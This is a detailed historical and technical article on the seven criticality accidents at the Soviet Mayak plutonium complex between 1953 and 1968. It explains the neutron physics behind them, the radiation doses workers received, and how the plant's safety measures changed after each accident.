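# The Mayak criticality accidents, 1953–1968, and secrecy as a barrier to safety learning

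## Criticality, plutonium processing and the Mayak plant

The Mayak Production Association is a nuclear complex near the closed town of Ozyorsk, in the southern Urals. The Soviet Union built it between 1945 and 1948 to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Between 1953 and 1968 it had seven criticality accidents. In each one, enough plutonium or enriched uranium collected in a single vessel to start an unplanned chain reaction, which released a burst of neutrons and gamma rays. Five workers died from the radiation. Others lost limbs, and one lost her sight. Specialists abroad learned the details only in the 1990s.

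Engineers class these events as process accidents because they happened in a plant that handles nuclear material rather than in a reactor or a planned experiment. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) is the standard catalogue, compiled jointly by American and Russian specialists. It lists 22 process accidents up to 1999: thirteen in Russia, seven in the United States, one in Britain and one in Japan. In 21 of them the material was in a solution or slurry, so the subject is almost entirely about wet chemistry and why fissile material can be more dangerous in a liquid than as solid metal.

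### Fission and critical mass

When a nucleus of plutonium-239 or uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two fragments. This process, called fission, releases energy, radiation and two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron may cause another fission, be absorbed without causing one, or escape the material. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If k is below 1, any chain of fissions dies out. If k is exactly 1, the chain continues at a steady rate and the material is critical. If k is above 1, the rate rises.

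How fast the power rises depends on the few neutrons that are released late. More than 99 per cent appear at the instant of fission, and the rest follow seconds or tens of seconds later, as the fission fragments decay. While the chain reaction can grow only with these delayed neutrons, power rises slowly enough for a reactor operator to control it. Once the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own, the material is prompt critical, and its power can multiply within thousandths of a second.

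The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that reaches k = 1 under stated conditions. There is no single figure for plutonium, and the spread is enormous. The values in Idaho National Laboratory's *Criticality Safety Basics for INL FMHs and CSOs* (2012), a training guide for staff who handle nuclear material, are for spheres with a thick layer of water around them:

| | Solid metal | Dissolved in water |
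|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 5.2 kg | 0.50 kg |
| Uranium-235 | 22.8 kg | 0.80 kg |

The columns differ because the solution contains water. Neutrons leave a fission at high speed, and a fast neutron is much less likely to split a plutonium-239 or uranium-235 nucleus than a slow one is. A neutron keeps nearly all its speed when it bounces off a heavy nucleus, but loses much of it when it hits a hydrogen nucleus, which has almost the same mass as the neutron. After a few such collisions in water the neutron is slow, and far less plutonium is needed to sustain a chain reaction. Physicists call this slowing moderation. Hydrogen also absorbs some neutrons, so beyond a certain point, adding water makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. Idaho National Laboratory puts the minimum concentration at which a uranium-235 solution can go critical at about 12 grams per litre; below that, no quantity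 is enough.

Water outside the vessel also makes criticality easier to reach, because it scatters escaping neutrons back in. A bare sphere of uranium-235 metal needs about 46.8 kg to go critical, roughly twice the mass needed under water. Concrete also reflects neutrons well, and so does a person standing close by, because the body is mostly water.

### Mass, volume, concentration and shape

Three of a plant's four main ways to keep k below 1 in a tank are limits on mass, volume and concentration. A mass limit caps the grams of plutonium allowed in one vessel. If the cap is below the smallest critical mass, the vessel is safe at any concentration and in any shape. But the operator must know how much plutonium the vessel already holds, which nobody can see through a steel wall. Limiting volume means using containers so small that too many neutrons escape to sustain a chain reaction, whatever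 the liquid is, but this requires many more transfers. Keeping the solution weak also works, unless the chemistry concentrates the plutonium, as when solids settle out or a solvent draws the metal from a large volume of water into a small layer on top.

Of the controls on criticality, vessel shape depends least on the operator. Fission releases neutrons throughout the liquid, and they escape through its surface, so a long, thin vessel loses a much larger share of them than a squat one of the same volume. A vessel has favourable geometry if it is narrow enough that the intended solution cannot go critical in it.

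The effect is easy to calculate for a cylinder of radius R, filled to height H. Reactor physicists measure its tendency to leak with a quantity called the buckling:

B² = (2.405/R)² + (π/H)²

The first term covers neutron escape through the curved side, and the second covers escape through the top and bottom. This simple form of the formula omits the extrapolation distance, a correction of a few centimetres needed because the neutron population does not drop to zero exactly at the surface.

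The Mayak vessel that went critical in 1953 contained 31 litres of liquid. It was 400 mm across, so the liquid stood about 24.7 cm deep. The side term is (2.405/20)², or 0.0145, and the end term is (π/24.7)², or 0.0162, so B² is about 0.031 per square centimetre. The same liquid would fill 2.4 metres of a pipe 127 mm across, the width of the storage vessels at the American Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The end term would then be negligible, the side term would be (2.405/6.35)², and B² would be about 0.143. By this measure, neutron leakage would be nearly five times as strong in the pipe.

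In the simplest version of the theory, M²B² neutrons leak out for every neutron the liquid absorbs, where M² depends on the liquid, not the vessel. For a solution that is mostly water, M² is around 30 square centimetres. The squat vessel then loses about 0.9 neutrons for each one absorbed, and the pipe loses about 4.3. To go critical in the pipe, the liquid would have to produce more than five new neutrons for each one it absorbed, but a plutonium fission releases only about three. On this estimate, no plutonium solution can go critical there, however concentrated it is.

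The true ratio is less than five because the neglected correction lowers both leakage figures, the pipe's by more. A water jacket or a nearby wall cuts leakage further, reducing the safety margin. Neutrons that leave one pipe can also enter the next, and McLaughlin and colleagues warn that enough favourable vessels placed close together can always go critical. Even so, they list avoiding unfavourable shapes first among their operational lessons.

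### Why an excursion stops, and why it can start again

An excursion is one burst of fission power. In a solution, the burst usually ends itself. The liquid heats up and expands, and the fission fragments break water molecules into hydrogen and oxygen, which form tiny bubbles. Both effects spread the plutonium through a larger volume, so more neutrons escape and k drops below 1. A violent burst may also throw liquid out of the vessel.

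French researchers tested this by making uranium solutions go critical in two series of experiments, CRAC and SILENE. McLaughlin and colleagues draw on these experiments, in which the first burst yielded about 10¹⁵ fissions per litre over a wide range of conditions. Only the fastest excursions yielded several times more.

Then the bubbles escape, the liquid settles, and k rises above 1 again, causing another, weaker burst after some 10 to 20 seconds. If nothing else changes, the bursts merge into a fluctuating plateau that can last for hours. At a Japanese fuel plant in 1999, the reaction ran for nearly twenty hours, until crews removed the cooling water around the vessel, which had been reflecting neutrons back in. A reaction that has stopped because the liquid is hot, or because some of it has splashed elsewhere, may also resume when the liquid cools or someone pours it back, so people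 cannot assume the vessel is safe to approach after the first burst ends.

Each of the seven Mayak accidents released a modest amount of energy. They produced between 1 × 10¹⁷ and 5.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions each, or roughly 3 to 18 megajoules, which a two-kilowatt kettle would use in about half an hour to two and a half hours. McLaughlin and colleagues record no equipment damage in any of the 22 process accidents. The harm came from radiation, mostly to people within a few metres.

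### What the doses mean

The accident records give doses in rad. One rad is a hundredth of a joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and 100 rad make one gray, the modern unit. Two related units, the rem and the sievert, also weight the dose by type of radiation, because neutrons do more biological damage per joule than gamma rays. A dose of 1,000 rad would warm a body by only a few thousandths of a degree. The injury comes instead from broken DNA, and it shows first in tissues whose cells divide quickly, such as the bone marrow and the lining of the gut.

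At about 100 rad to the whole body, some people feel sick within hours and their blood counts dip for some weeks. Nearly all recover, with a somewhat higher risk of cancer later in life. Around 400 rad kills roughly half of those who get no treatment. A dose of 1,000 rad, spread evenly, destroys the bone marrow, damages the gut and usually kills within weeks, even in hospital. The Mayak operator whose dose in 1953 the investigators put at 1,000 rad lost both legs but lived for another 35 years. Presumably his body was exposed very unevenly, which a single dose figure does not show. At 6,000 rad the circulation and the nervous system fail, and no treatment helps. Three Mayak workers who received about that dose in 1958, with an uncertainty of 2,000 rad either way, died within five or six days.

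### Mayak in the early 1950s

Mayak's first production reactor started up in June 1948 and supplied the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb test the following year. Three more reactors, each designed for three times the first one's power, were running by September 1952. The site was secret and did not appear on public Soviet maps. Its chemical plants had to keep pace with the reactors, and this determined the choice of equipment. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, nearly all the process vessels in Russia before the first accident had unfavourable geometry, because wide vessels gave the highest output.

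Neutrons in the reactors turned a little of the uranium in the fuel rods into plutonium. Workers dissolved the rods in acid, separated out the plutonium as a nitrate solution, and purified it in several steps. Each operation on this valuable solution could upset one of the four controls. In precipitation, a reagent such as oxalic acid turns the dissolved metal into a solid that sinks, forming a concentrated layer at the bottom of a dilute solution. In filtration, a vacuum pulls the liquid through a cloth that holds back the solid, and any solid that slips through may settle in the vessel below. Solvent extraction, which Mayak staff were working with by the 1960s, uses an organic phase, a solvent that does not mix with water and can draw plutonium or uranium out of a dilute solution and concentrate it. The complex handled highly enriched uranium in similar ways.

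Between purification and the next stage, workers held the plutonium solution in what McLaughlin and colleagues call a staging area, where they mixed, diluted, measured and sampled it. In May 1952 the plant put seven steel vessels of about 40 litres each into a concrete cell there. Seven were too few for the volume of solution, so the plant added eight more in the corridor outside. Operators moved solution between the two rows by vacuum, through hoses up to seven metres long that they connected by hand. Each vessel was limited to 500 grams of plutonium. Three of the seven vessels in the cell were to stay empty at all times, so that the full ones would exchange fewer neutrons.

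Teams of two or three people worked around the clock in four six-hour shifts. Each team began by reading its written instructions, and it knew what a vessel contained only from the log. The staging area had no radiation instruments, and the building had no criticality alarm, a system of detectors that sounds an evacuation signal when an excursion occurs. One staff physicist handled criticality safety part-time, and the operators had no training in it.

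Until the plant began its own measurements in late 1957, Soviet staff estimated the critical sizes, concentrations, masses and volumes of solutions by calculation, because Russia had no experimental results that applied directly. Secrecy was probably not the only reason for this gap, since the first compilations of such data anywhere date from the late 1950s. An exception came from the 1953 accident, whose investigators ran experiments as well as calculations for the vessel involved and concluded that 30 litres of solution would go critical in it with 825 grams of plutonium. The 500-gram limit was about 40 per cent below that mass, a margin that depended on the log being right.

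## The first three accidents: 1953, 1957 and January 1958

### 15 March 1953: five litres missing from the log

On Sunday 15 March 1953, the shift team in the staging area had written instructions to expect two deliveries of plutonium solution to the vessels in the concrete cell. The log, which was wrong, listed a total of 1,863 grams of plutonium in vessels 1 to 4 and none in vessels 5, 6 and 7. Even by these figures, staff were ignoring both rules for the cell. Vessels 2 and 4 contained plutonium although they were two of the three that had to stay empty, and vessels 1, 3 and 4 each held more than the permitted 500 grams.

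To prepare for the first delivery, the team planned to move the contents of vessels 2 and 4 into vessel 18, one of the eight in the corridor. According to the log, it was empty too. The transfer would have put 624 grams of plutonium into it, which was over the limit but about 200 grams short of the 825 needed for criticality. But vessel 18 already held five litres that somebody had moved from vessel 1 before the shift began, without recording it. The investigators never found out who had done this or when.

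| Solution in vessel 18 | Volume (litres) | Plutonium (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| From vessel 2 | 10 | 58 |
| From vessel 4 | 16 | 566 |
| **Total the team expected** | **26** | **624** |
| From vessel 1, not in the log | 5 | 224 |
| **Actual total** | **31** | **848** |

The total is uncertain by 45 grams either way, so it matches the critical amount about as closely as can be established. The extra five litres increased the amount of plutonium by more than a third. They also raised the liquid level from about 20.7 to 24.7 cm, which reduced neutron leakage by almost a fifth, according to the buckling formula.

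Keeping to the 500-gram limit would probably have prevented the accident. If the team had put no more than 500 grams into the vessel it believed to be empty, the hidden 224 grams would have brought the total to at most 724 grams, about 12 per cent below the critical amount, assuming a similar volume of liquid. The planned 624 grams would also have been safe if the log had been right. The vessel went critical because the log was wrong and the team ignored the limit, which allowed for such mistakes.

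During the transfer, one operator stood beside vessel 18 in the corridor while the other worked in the cell, near vessels 2 and 4. After the transfer, the operator in the corridor disconnected the hose. The liquid foamed, gas rushed out of the vessel, and the steel felt hot under his hands. His colleague noticed solution in the vacuum trap, a glass vessel that kept liquid out of the pump. The operator in the corridor immediately reconnected the hose, and they decided to draw all the solution back into vessel 4.

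This could easily have caused another excursion. Vessel 4 had the same dimensions as vessel 18, and it stood beside vessel 3, which held 567 grams of plutonium behind a plate of cadmium, a metal that absorbs slow neutrons. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, no excursion occurred because some of the solution had gone into the trap, leaving too little for a chain reaction. The operators then added water and nitric acid to cool and dilute the remaining solution, and divided it between two other vessels in the corridor.

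Neither realised that there had been a chain reaction. They expected no harm to their health and decided not to report what they had seen. They continued the shift's work and took a delivery containing 614 grams of plutonium into vessel 5, which put yet another vessel over the limit. *100 месяцев в Челябинске-40* (Вальский, 2005), the memoir of a physicist who arrived that February, describes written instructions at Mayak's main chemical site that used false names for materials, such as "copper" for plutonium, though staff soon got used to them.

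Two days later, the man who had stood beside vessel 18 suddenly fell ill and asked for medical help. The plant began to investigate only then. The investigators put his dose at 1,000 rad and his colleague's at 100 rad. The man who had stood beside the vessel lost both legs but survived. Vargo (1999), in *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*, wrongly inferred from his dose that he had died within a week.

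Vargo, who worked at an American government laboratory, wrote from notes on a lecture that the Russian specialist Vladimir Frolov gave in 1997. Frolov later co-wrote McLaughlin and colleagues' account, so agreement between the two accounts is not independent confirmation. The later account deserves more weight where they differ, because its compilers had the original Russian notes and could question people who knew the accidents at first hand.

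Nobody measured the burst, so the estimate of its size depends on a guess about how much the solution warmed. The solution had seemed to be at or near boiling point, and the investigators took this to mean that it had warmed by 60°C. Heating 31 litres of water by that much takes about 7.8 megajoules. At roughly 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per fission, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁷ fissions, which McLaughlin and colleagues give as about 2 × 10¹⁷ and Vargo as 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

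### 21 April 1957: uranium behind the filter

Four years later another vessel at Mayak went critical, this time while the operator was following the rules. The building handled highly enriched uranium, about 90 per cent uranium-235. Staff worked at gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with a window and built-in gloves for handling the contents. A room typically held several, about two metres apart and connected by pipes and vacuum lines.

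Operators used the glovebox in this accident to recover uranium from the impure solution left over from metal purification. The operator mixed about ten litres of the solution, containing a few hundred grams of uranium, with oxalic acid in a heated vessel with a stirrer to precipitate uranyl oxalate. A vacuum drew the mixture into a holding tank, and from there it drained through a filter cloth into a receiving vessel. The receiving vessel was a horizontal cylinder, 45 cm across and 65 cm long, that held about 100 litres when full.

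The main safeguard was a limit of 800 grams of uranium per batch. Staff calculated the mass of each batch from its volume and concentration, usually correctly, but they did not reliably track how much uranium each batch left behind. Uranyl oxalate dissolves more readily in a hot or acidic liquid, but the glovebox had no thermometer, and the operator heated each batch for about ten minutes. If the liquid came out too hot or too acidic, extra uranium stayed dissolved and passed through the filter cloth. As the liquid cooled in the receiving vessel, some of this uranium came out of solution and formed a thin, hard crust on the lower wall. The investigators suspected that small defects in the cloth had also let some solid through.

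Operators had to compare the uranium going into the glovebox with the uranium coming out. If the difference was less than 5 per cent, they could start the next batch, and if it was more, they had to clean the vessels. But 5 per cent of a full batch is 40 grams, and apparently nothing limited the number of batches between cleanings as long as each one passed. With a loss of just under 40 grams each time, some 85 full batches could leave about 3.4 kg in the receiving vessel without any of them failing the test.

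Only the scheduled cleaning would have removed such a build-up. Two months before the accident, the plant had replaced mechanical cleaning, which exposed staff to contamination and held up production, with an acid flush that it assumed would be enough. McLaughlin and colleagues consider this change a likely major cause. Staff had no convenient way to look inside the vessel. Radiation control staff checked for uranium from outside the glovebox with portable gamma instruments, but they had reported no increase.

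On 21 April the operator was filtering what seemed to be an ordinary batch. The operator saw through the window that the filter cloth was bulging upwards. Gas then burst out and threw some of the solid onto the glovebox floor. The operator instinctively gathered it up by hand, put it back in the filter, and within seconds began to feel ill.

Gas kept coming for about ten minutes, until enough liquid had gone into the vacuum trap of the next glovebox to stop the reaction. The others in the room were puzzled by the gas and by their colleague's sudden sickness. A radiation control worker called to the scene worked out what had happened. 15 to 20 minutes after the accident began, this worker measured intense gamma radiation coming from the receiving vessel and ordered everyone out.

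Analysts estimated the operator's dose from a blood test. Neutrons turn some of the body's ordinary sodium into radioactive sodium-24, so the amount in the blood indicates neutron exposure. Seventeen hours after the accident, the operator's blood contained 245 becquerels (decays per second) of sodium-24 per cubic centimetre, which analysts took to mean that the body as a whole had absorbed roughly 3,000 rad. The operator survived for only twelve days. Vargo, working without a measured dose, inferred 750 to 1,000 rad from the time to death alone, which is weaker evidence than the blood test. Five other people in the room received estimated doses of more than 300 rad. All five had radiation sickness and recovered without apparent long-term effects.

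When staff dismantled the glovebox, they found 3.06 kg of uranium-235 in the receiving vessel, partly as the hard crust and partly as a loose precipitate. This is nearly four times the 0.80 kg of uranium-235 that can go critical in water under ideal conditions. At 90 per cent enrichment, it corresponds to 3.4 kg of total uranium, the figure Vargo gives for the precipitate. The vessel could hold so much because the uranium lay spread out along the bottom, where many neutrons escaped. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that this shape needed 2.8 times as much uranium-235 to go critical as a sphere would have.

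The two accounts also differ over whom to blame. Vargo lists a lack of regular cleaning, errors in accounting for uranium and an unchecked filter, which suggests careless staff. McLaughlin and colleagues find that the operator followed the available procedures and broke none of the criticality controls. On this more detailed account, the procedures themselves allowed uranium to collect as long as each loss was small, so following them more strictly would not have helped.

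### 2 January 1958: lifting the experimental vessel

After the 1957 accident, Mayak decided to measure critical masses instead of relying on calculations. A small team set up its equipment in a separate room of the main process building, close to the supply of uranium solution. By the New Year it had been working there for about two months. It was to bring solutions to criticality under control, to find out how much the plant's vessels could safely hold.

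The team used the standard method, adding solution in measured amounts from a three-litre cylinder above the vessel. A source in a central tube supplied neutrons at a steady rate, and a detector underneath counted those that leaked out. Below criticality, every chain the source starts eventually dies out, and the total number of neutrons is proportional to 1/(1 − k). As k approaches 1, the count rises without limit and its inverse falls towards zero. By plotting the inverse after each addition, the team could predict the critical volume before reaching it.

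During a measurement the experimenters sat at a control panel a few metres away, behind a tank of water half a metre thick. The apparatus also had an emergency dump tank and a cadmium plate that an electromagnet could drop to absorb neutrons. These measures did not protect people standing next to the vessel to empty it.

The accident happened on the first working day after the New Year holiday. The team had a new vessel, a steel cylinder 75 cm across with a capacity of more than 400 litres, similar to those in common use at the plant. It was bolted to a stand 0.8 metres above the concrete floor and at least 1.5 metres from any wall, so that few escaping neutrons would scatter back into it. The written procedure after an experiment was to drain the solution through a pipe into six-litre bottles of favourable geometry until the vessel was empty.

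The team filled some of the bottles and judged that the remaining solution was far below the critical amount. About 58 litres were left, enough to fill some ten more bottles. To save time, they decided to pour it out by hand. They took out the neutron source and its tube and unbolted the vessel, which the stand's design made fairly easy. When three of them lifted the vessel and began to move it, the solution became prompt critical.

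Their judgement had been sound only while the vessel stayed on its stand. The remaining solution contained about 22 kg of uranium-235, and McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that a little over 5 kg would have gone critical as a sphere. In a vessel this wide, however, the solution formed a layer only about 13 cm deep, and this flat shape prevented a chain reaction by letting enough neutrons escape. In the buckling formula, the side term for such a layer is about 0.004 and the end term about 0.056, so more than nine-tenths of the neutron leakage was through the top and bottom.

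Three people can hardly lift a wide vessel of liquid without tilting it. With a tilt of ten degrees, the depth would grow from 13 cm to almost 20 at the low edge and fall to less than 7 cm at the opposite edge. Neutrons in the deeper part then have further to travel before they escape, so more of them cause fissions. By the same formula, the same 58 litres in a cylinder 42 cm wide and 42 cm high would leak neutrons less than a third as strongly, but the liquid could go critical in a much flatter shape than that.

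The bodies of the three experimenters gripping the vessel added to the effect by reflecting some of the escaping neutrons back into the solution. On its stand, the vessel had had almost nothing near it that could reflect neutrons. Moving it closer to the concrete floor would have had a similar effect. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the accident to both the reflection and the change of shape, but give no figures for either. Since so little of the leakage was through the sides, the change of shape probably mattered more, unless the three were leaning over the top.

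Removing the neutron source may have made the burst worse. A chain reaction needs a neutron to start it, and the source would have supplied plenty as soon as k passed 1. Without it, there were only about 100 background neutrons a second. McLaughlin and colleagues think the reaction therefore began late, after the movement of the vessel had raised k further. A rise in k of less than one per cent is enough to go from critical to prompt critical.

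The experimenters saw a flash, and the solution shot up to the ceiling, about five metres above. The single burst produced about 2 × 10¹⁷ fissions, more than three times as many per litre as the usual first burst in the French experiments. The three dropped the vessel. Together with a fourth member of the team, who had been standing about 2.5 metres away, they went straight to the change room to shower and then to hospital.

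McLaughlin and colleagues give a dose of about 6,000 rad for each of the three who lifted the vessel and 600 rad for the fourth. *Острая лучевая болезнь в результате аварии критичности на предприятии атомной промышленности* (Азизова, Мосеева and Брикс, 2023), a study based on the medical records, gives estimates between about 7,000 and 13,000 rad for two of the three and between 3,000 and 4,900 rad for the third. Within 30 seconds, one was too weak to walk, and within ten minutes all three were vomiting.

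The two men with the higher doses were confused from the first hours, and their blood pressure fell sharply. They died on the sixth and seventh days, with swelling of the brain and failing circulation. The third died on the tenth day from widespread tissue death in his muscles and the lining of his digestive tract. These dates are more reliable than the five to six days that McLaughlin and colleagues give, because they come from the patients' records and the man with the lowest dose lived longest, as expected.

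The fourth experimenter, a woman of 33, received between about 700 and 1,200 rad, according to Азизова and colleagues. She recovered within three months without any modern treatments and went back to work at the plant. Two years later she had cataracts, and she eventually lost the sight of both eyes. She died of lung cancer in 1982. Before the accident, routine work at Mayak had already given her 3.59 sieverts (359 rem) of gamma radiation, more than thirty times as much as any of the men, so it is impossible to say how much the accident contributed to her cancer.

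### What the three accidents had in common

All three vessels were wide, but the liquid in them had very different shapes. The reconstructions by McLaughlin and colleagues, which leave out details such as the vessel walls, allow a rough comparison:

| | 1953 | 1957 | 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel diameter | 40 cm | 45 cm | 75 cm |
| Fissile material present | 0.81 kg plutonium-239 | 3.06 kg uranium-235 | 22 kg uranium-235 |
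| Critical mass as a sphere | 0.67 kg | 1.09 kg | 5.24 kg |
| Ratio of the two masses | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

In 1953 the liquid was already fairly compact, and a modest excess of plutonium was enough to make it critical. In 1957 and 1958 the material lay in a shallow layer, which allowed much more of it to collect before it went critical. A vessel holding several critical masses in this way can seem safe but go critical when somebody tilts it.

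Narrow vessels would have made the mistakes of 1953 and 1957 far less dangerous. In a sufficiently narrow pipe, five litres of unrecorded solution would have caused an accounting error but no chain reaction, and uranium oxalate would probably have blocked a narrow receiving vessel before it caused one. The 1958 experiment needed a wide vessel because the plant used wide vessels and its staff did not know exactly how much they could safely hold.

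None of the three buildings had a criticality alarm. An alarm would have made the most difference in 1957, when five people could have avoided part of their dose by leaving at once instead of staying in the room for 15 to 20 minutes. About five and a half hours after that accident, the radiation 1.5 metres from the vessel was still 18 roentgens an hour, which would give a person roughly 18 rad an hour. By the usual rule of thumb, radiation from fresh fission products falls in proportion to time to the power of −1.2, so the dose rate at that distance would have been about 700 rad an hour, or more than 10 a minute, at the time of the evacuation, and higher before that.

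In 1953 an alarm would have warned the operators to leave instead of handling the solution again, and it would have revealed the accident two days earlier, though it could not have prevented the exposure from the burst. In 1958 an alarm would have made no difference, because the experimenters knew at once what had happened and left.

The operators in 1953 and 1957 had no training in criticality, and they reacted as if to a chemical upset. They cooled the liquid, moved it, or put the spilled solid back where it came from. Four years after the 1953 accident, Mayak was still putting people to work with enriched uranium without teaching them how to recognize an excursion.

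The team in the January 1958 accident knew about criticality, because measuring it was their job. But McLaughlin and colleagues say one cause was that the team did not know how sharply k can rise when a shallow layer of solution changes shape. They had previously measured smaller vessels and had never experimented with one so wide.

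## What Mayak changed after each accident

Within a few years of its first accidents, Mayak had changed how its staff detected and reacted to excursions. It took until the second half of the 1960s to replace most of the wide vessels in which excursions could happen. After the three accidents of the 1950s, Mayak had four more between December 1960 and December 1968. The table below lists the remedies McLaughlin and colleagues record for all seven. "None recorded" means they mention no remedy, although the plant may have adopted one.

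| Accident | Alarm present | Highest doses | Remedy | Time until work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1953 | No | 1,000 and 100 rad | None recorded | None: the operators finished their shift |
| April 1957 | No | 3,000 rad; five people above 300 rad | Radiation meter on the glovebox, new instructions, more training | A few days, with essentially the same equipment |
| January 1958 | No | About 6,000 rad (three people) and 600 rad | End of the experiments | Never |
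| December 1960 | Yes | About 2 rem | One new vessel of favourable geometry | Not recorded |
| September 1962 | Yes | No significant dose | None recorded | A short stoppage to clean up |
| December 1965 | Yes | 0.3 rem | Favourable geometry for about 94% of process equipment, over two to three years | Several days |
| December 1968 | Yes | 2,450 and 700 rem | End of a research operation in the building | Not recorded |

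The later doses are in rem rather than rad, but the contrast is far too large for the unit to matter.

### Alarms and evacuation

After the 1957 accident, Mayak put a radiation meter on the glovebox involved. Eight months later, the building where the experimenters lifted their vessel still had no alarm. At least one plutonium building had alarms by December 1960, and the buildings where the next three accidents happened also had them. McLaughlin and colleagues do not say when or why Mayak installed them. Vargo writes that the 1962 building had no monitoring system, then describes an alarm going off there, and notes the contradiction.

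The gamma detectors in 1960 and 1962 triggered at 110 milliroentgens an hour. Hours after the 1957 accident, the level near the vessel was more than 100 times that.

Twelve people received 100 rad or more in the three accidents without alarms, compared with two in the four accidents with alarms. Alarms explain only part of this difference, because they cannot protect anyone at the vessel from a fast first burst.

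In 1960 the alarm probably made a large difference. An operator working alone was drawing plutonium solution by vacuum into a holding vessel when the nearest detector, about 4.5 metres away, began to sound intermittently. The operator left the transfer running and went to tell the shift supervisor. Shortly afterwards the whole alarm system sounded continuously, and everyone went to an underground tunnel. Excursions continued for nearly two hours. McLaughlin and colleagues think that leaving the room may have saved the operator's life. They put the highest dose at about 2 rem, while Vargo reports up to 5 rads.

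Luck may have played a bigger part in 1962, when a vessel of plutonium residues went critical shortly after midnight. The operators may have been on a break. Vargo credits both their distance and the glovebox's 50 mm of lead shielding with protecting them. But the investigators found no radioactive sodium in anyone's blood, which means few neutrons had reached them. Lead does little to stop neutrons, so distance probably did more to protect them from the first burst. The alarm mattered more for the second burst and the third, which was the largest, because by then the staff were in the tunnel and managers were keeping the next shift out of the building.

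The 1965 accident released more energy than any of the other six, yet nobody received more than 0.3 rem. When the nearest alarm sounded briefly, an operator who was cleaning the glovebox went to the control room, as the training required. More distant alarms went off one after another, which suggested that the power was rising too slowly for the solution to be prompt critical. Ten more excursions occurred after the evacuation.

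In 1968 the alarm sounded at once, but too late to protect the operator, who was pouring plutonium-rich solvent into a 60-litre vessel, received about 700 rem and later lost both legs. The shift supervisor evacuated, then tricked the radiation control supervisor into leaving, went back to the vessel and disturbed it. This caused another burst, which gave him a fatal dose of about 2,450 rem. The other 27 people stayed away, and the highest dose among them was 1.64 rem.

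### Stopping a reaction safely

Mayak also improved at handling a vessel that had gone critical. In 1953 two operators had moved the hot solution by hose without knowing what had happened. In 1960 three operators waited for the radiation to dip between bursts, then ran in and set the valves in 10 to 12 seconds. They drew off only five litres so that the next vessel would not also go critical.

In 1962 the staff operated the heater, stirrer and drain from a room about 30 metres away. Three years later the emergency team decided that draining the vessel would keep people beside it for too long, so a senior physicist dropped in a ball of crumpled cadmium foil, which absorbed neutrons as it dissolved. This took about 20 seconds, and the physicist took care not to disturb the liquid, which could have set off another excursion.

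These operations needed people who understood criticality, and Mayak had more of them than in 1953, when one physicist worked on criticality part-time. In 1960 the head of the site's safety organisation and a technical specialist arrived about an hour after the alarm. In 1962 the organisation's manager brought physicists, who took over the recovery. McLaughlin and colleagues do not describe the size of this organisation or its power over production. The 1968 accident suggests its authority was limited, because a shift supervisor got past a safety officer who had forbidden him to go on.

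### One vessel at a time

After the 1957 accident, the plant introduced instructions and a meter to deal with the way uranium had built up in that glovebox. It took the glovebox apart, cleaned it and reassembled it with essentially the same equipment. Its one recorded attempt at a general remedy was the programme of critical experiments, which it ended after the deaths of January 1958.

In 1960 the plant changed the shape of only one vessel, the holding vessel where the excursion had happened. It was one of several vessels that the plutonium passed through during purification. The only criticality control on the whole sequence was a 400-gram limit on the first vessel, which was 500 mm wide. That vessel had received 682 grams, and a shift production engineer had deliberately changed its log to show 400. The engineer then sent another 115 grams to the next vessel.

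Mayak immediately replaced the 350 mm wide holding vessel. McLaughlin and colleagues mention no change to the first vessel or the two 400 mm vessels after it, and no new check on the log. Staff could still overload a batch in the same way, and it would still pass through wide vessels.

Mayak's mass limits were strict enough. In 1957 it allowed 800 grams of uranium per batch, of which about 720 grams was uranium-235, and in 1960 it allowed 400 grams of plutonium. Both amounts are below the smallest that can go critical in water. But the log was wrong in 1960, as it had been in 1953, and a stricter limit would not have corrected it. In 1960 the plant recovered about 1,000 grams of plutonium, two and a half times the limit.

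### The same dissolver in 1962 and 1965

The accidents of 1962 and 1965 both happened in dissolvers, heated vessels in which staff used nitric acid to recover metal from solid residues. Each vessel had a capacity of 100 litres and was 450 mm across.

| | 1962 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
| Amount in the vessel | 1.32 kg | 2.2 kg |
| Multiple of the limit | About 3 | More than 7 |
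| Time from end of heating and mixing to first alarm | About 3 hours | About 10 minutes |
| Excursions | 3 | 11 |

Mixing keeps undissolved particles spread through the liquid. When it stops, they sink and concentrate the fissile material near the bottom, so fewer neutrons escape. Cooling concentrates the material further, because the liquid contracts and less of the solid dissolves.

After the first excursion in the 1962 accident, staff turned the vessel's heater and stirrer back on, which lowered k. When they turned them off again, the vessel went critical a second time. After the third excursion they left both running until they had drained the vessel. At the bottom they found 660 grams of solids containing 391 grams of plutonium, almost 30 per cent of all the plutonium in the vessel.

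Mayak's managers and safety physicists had direct evidence in 1962 that an overloaded dissolver could go critical when mixing stopped. In December 1965 an operator switched off the heat and mixing in the uranium dissolver after 40 minutes, though the procedure required at least 90. The glovebox was due for its regular cleaning before the next shift. McLaughlin and colleagues do not report finding solids, but the short run and the excursion ten minutes later suggest that much of the batch had not dissolved.

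The plant may also have learned from the 1962 accident to sample residues and separate the rich ones. At that time staff assumed that residues contained 1 per cent plutonium, the historical average, and had no practical way to measure the plutonium in each can. Richer cans stood in the same glovebox as ordinary ones, with labels that were hard to read. In 1965 staff on the uranium line sampled each batch, and its rules required them to send rich residues elsewhere. However, the uranium line may always have worked that way.

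The safeguard failed because the laboratory gave the operator the wrong result by telephone. It had found 44 per cent uranium in batch 1726, but reported the result for batch 1826, which was 0.32 per cent. A supervisor had already broken the rules by sending the rich batch through furnaces reserved for poor residues. These mistakes would have been much less dangerous in a narrow dissolver.

Mayak then replaced about 94 per cent of the process equipment with vessels of favourable geometry. McLaughlin and colleagues do not specify whether this figure covers the whole complex or only the area of the accident. Normal operations resumed within several days, so wide vessels must have stayed in use during the replacement.

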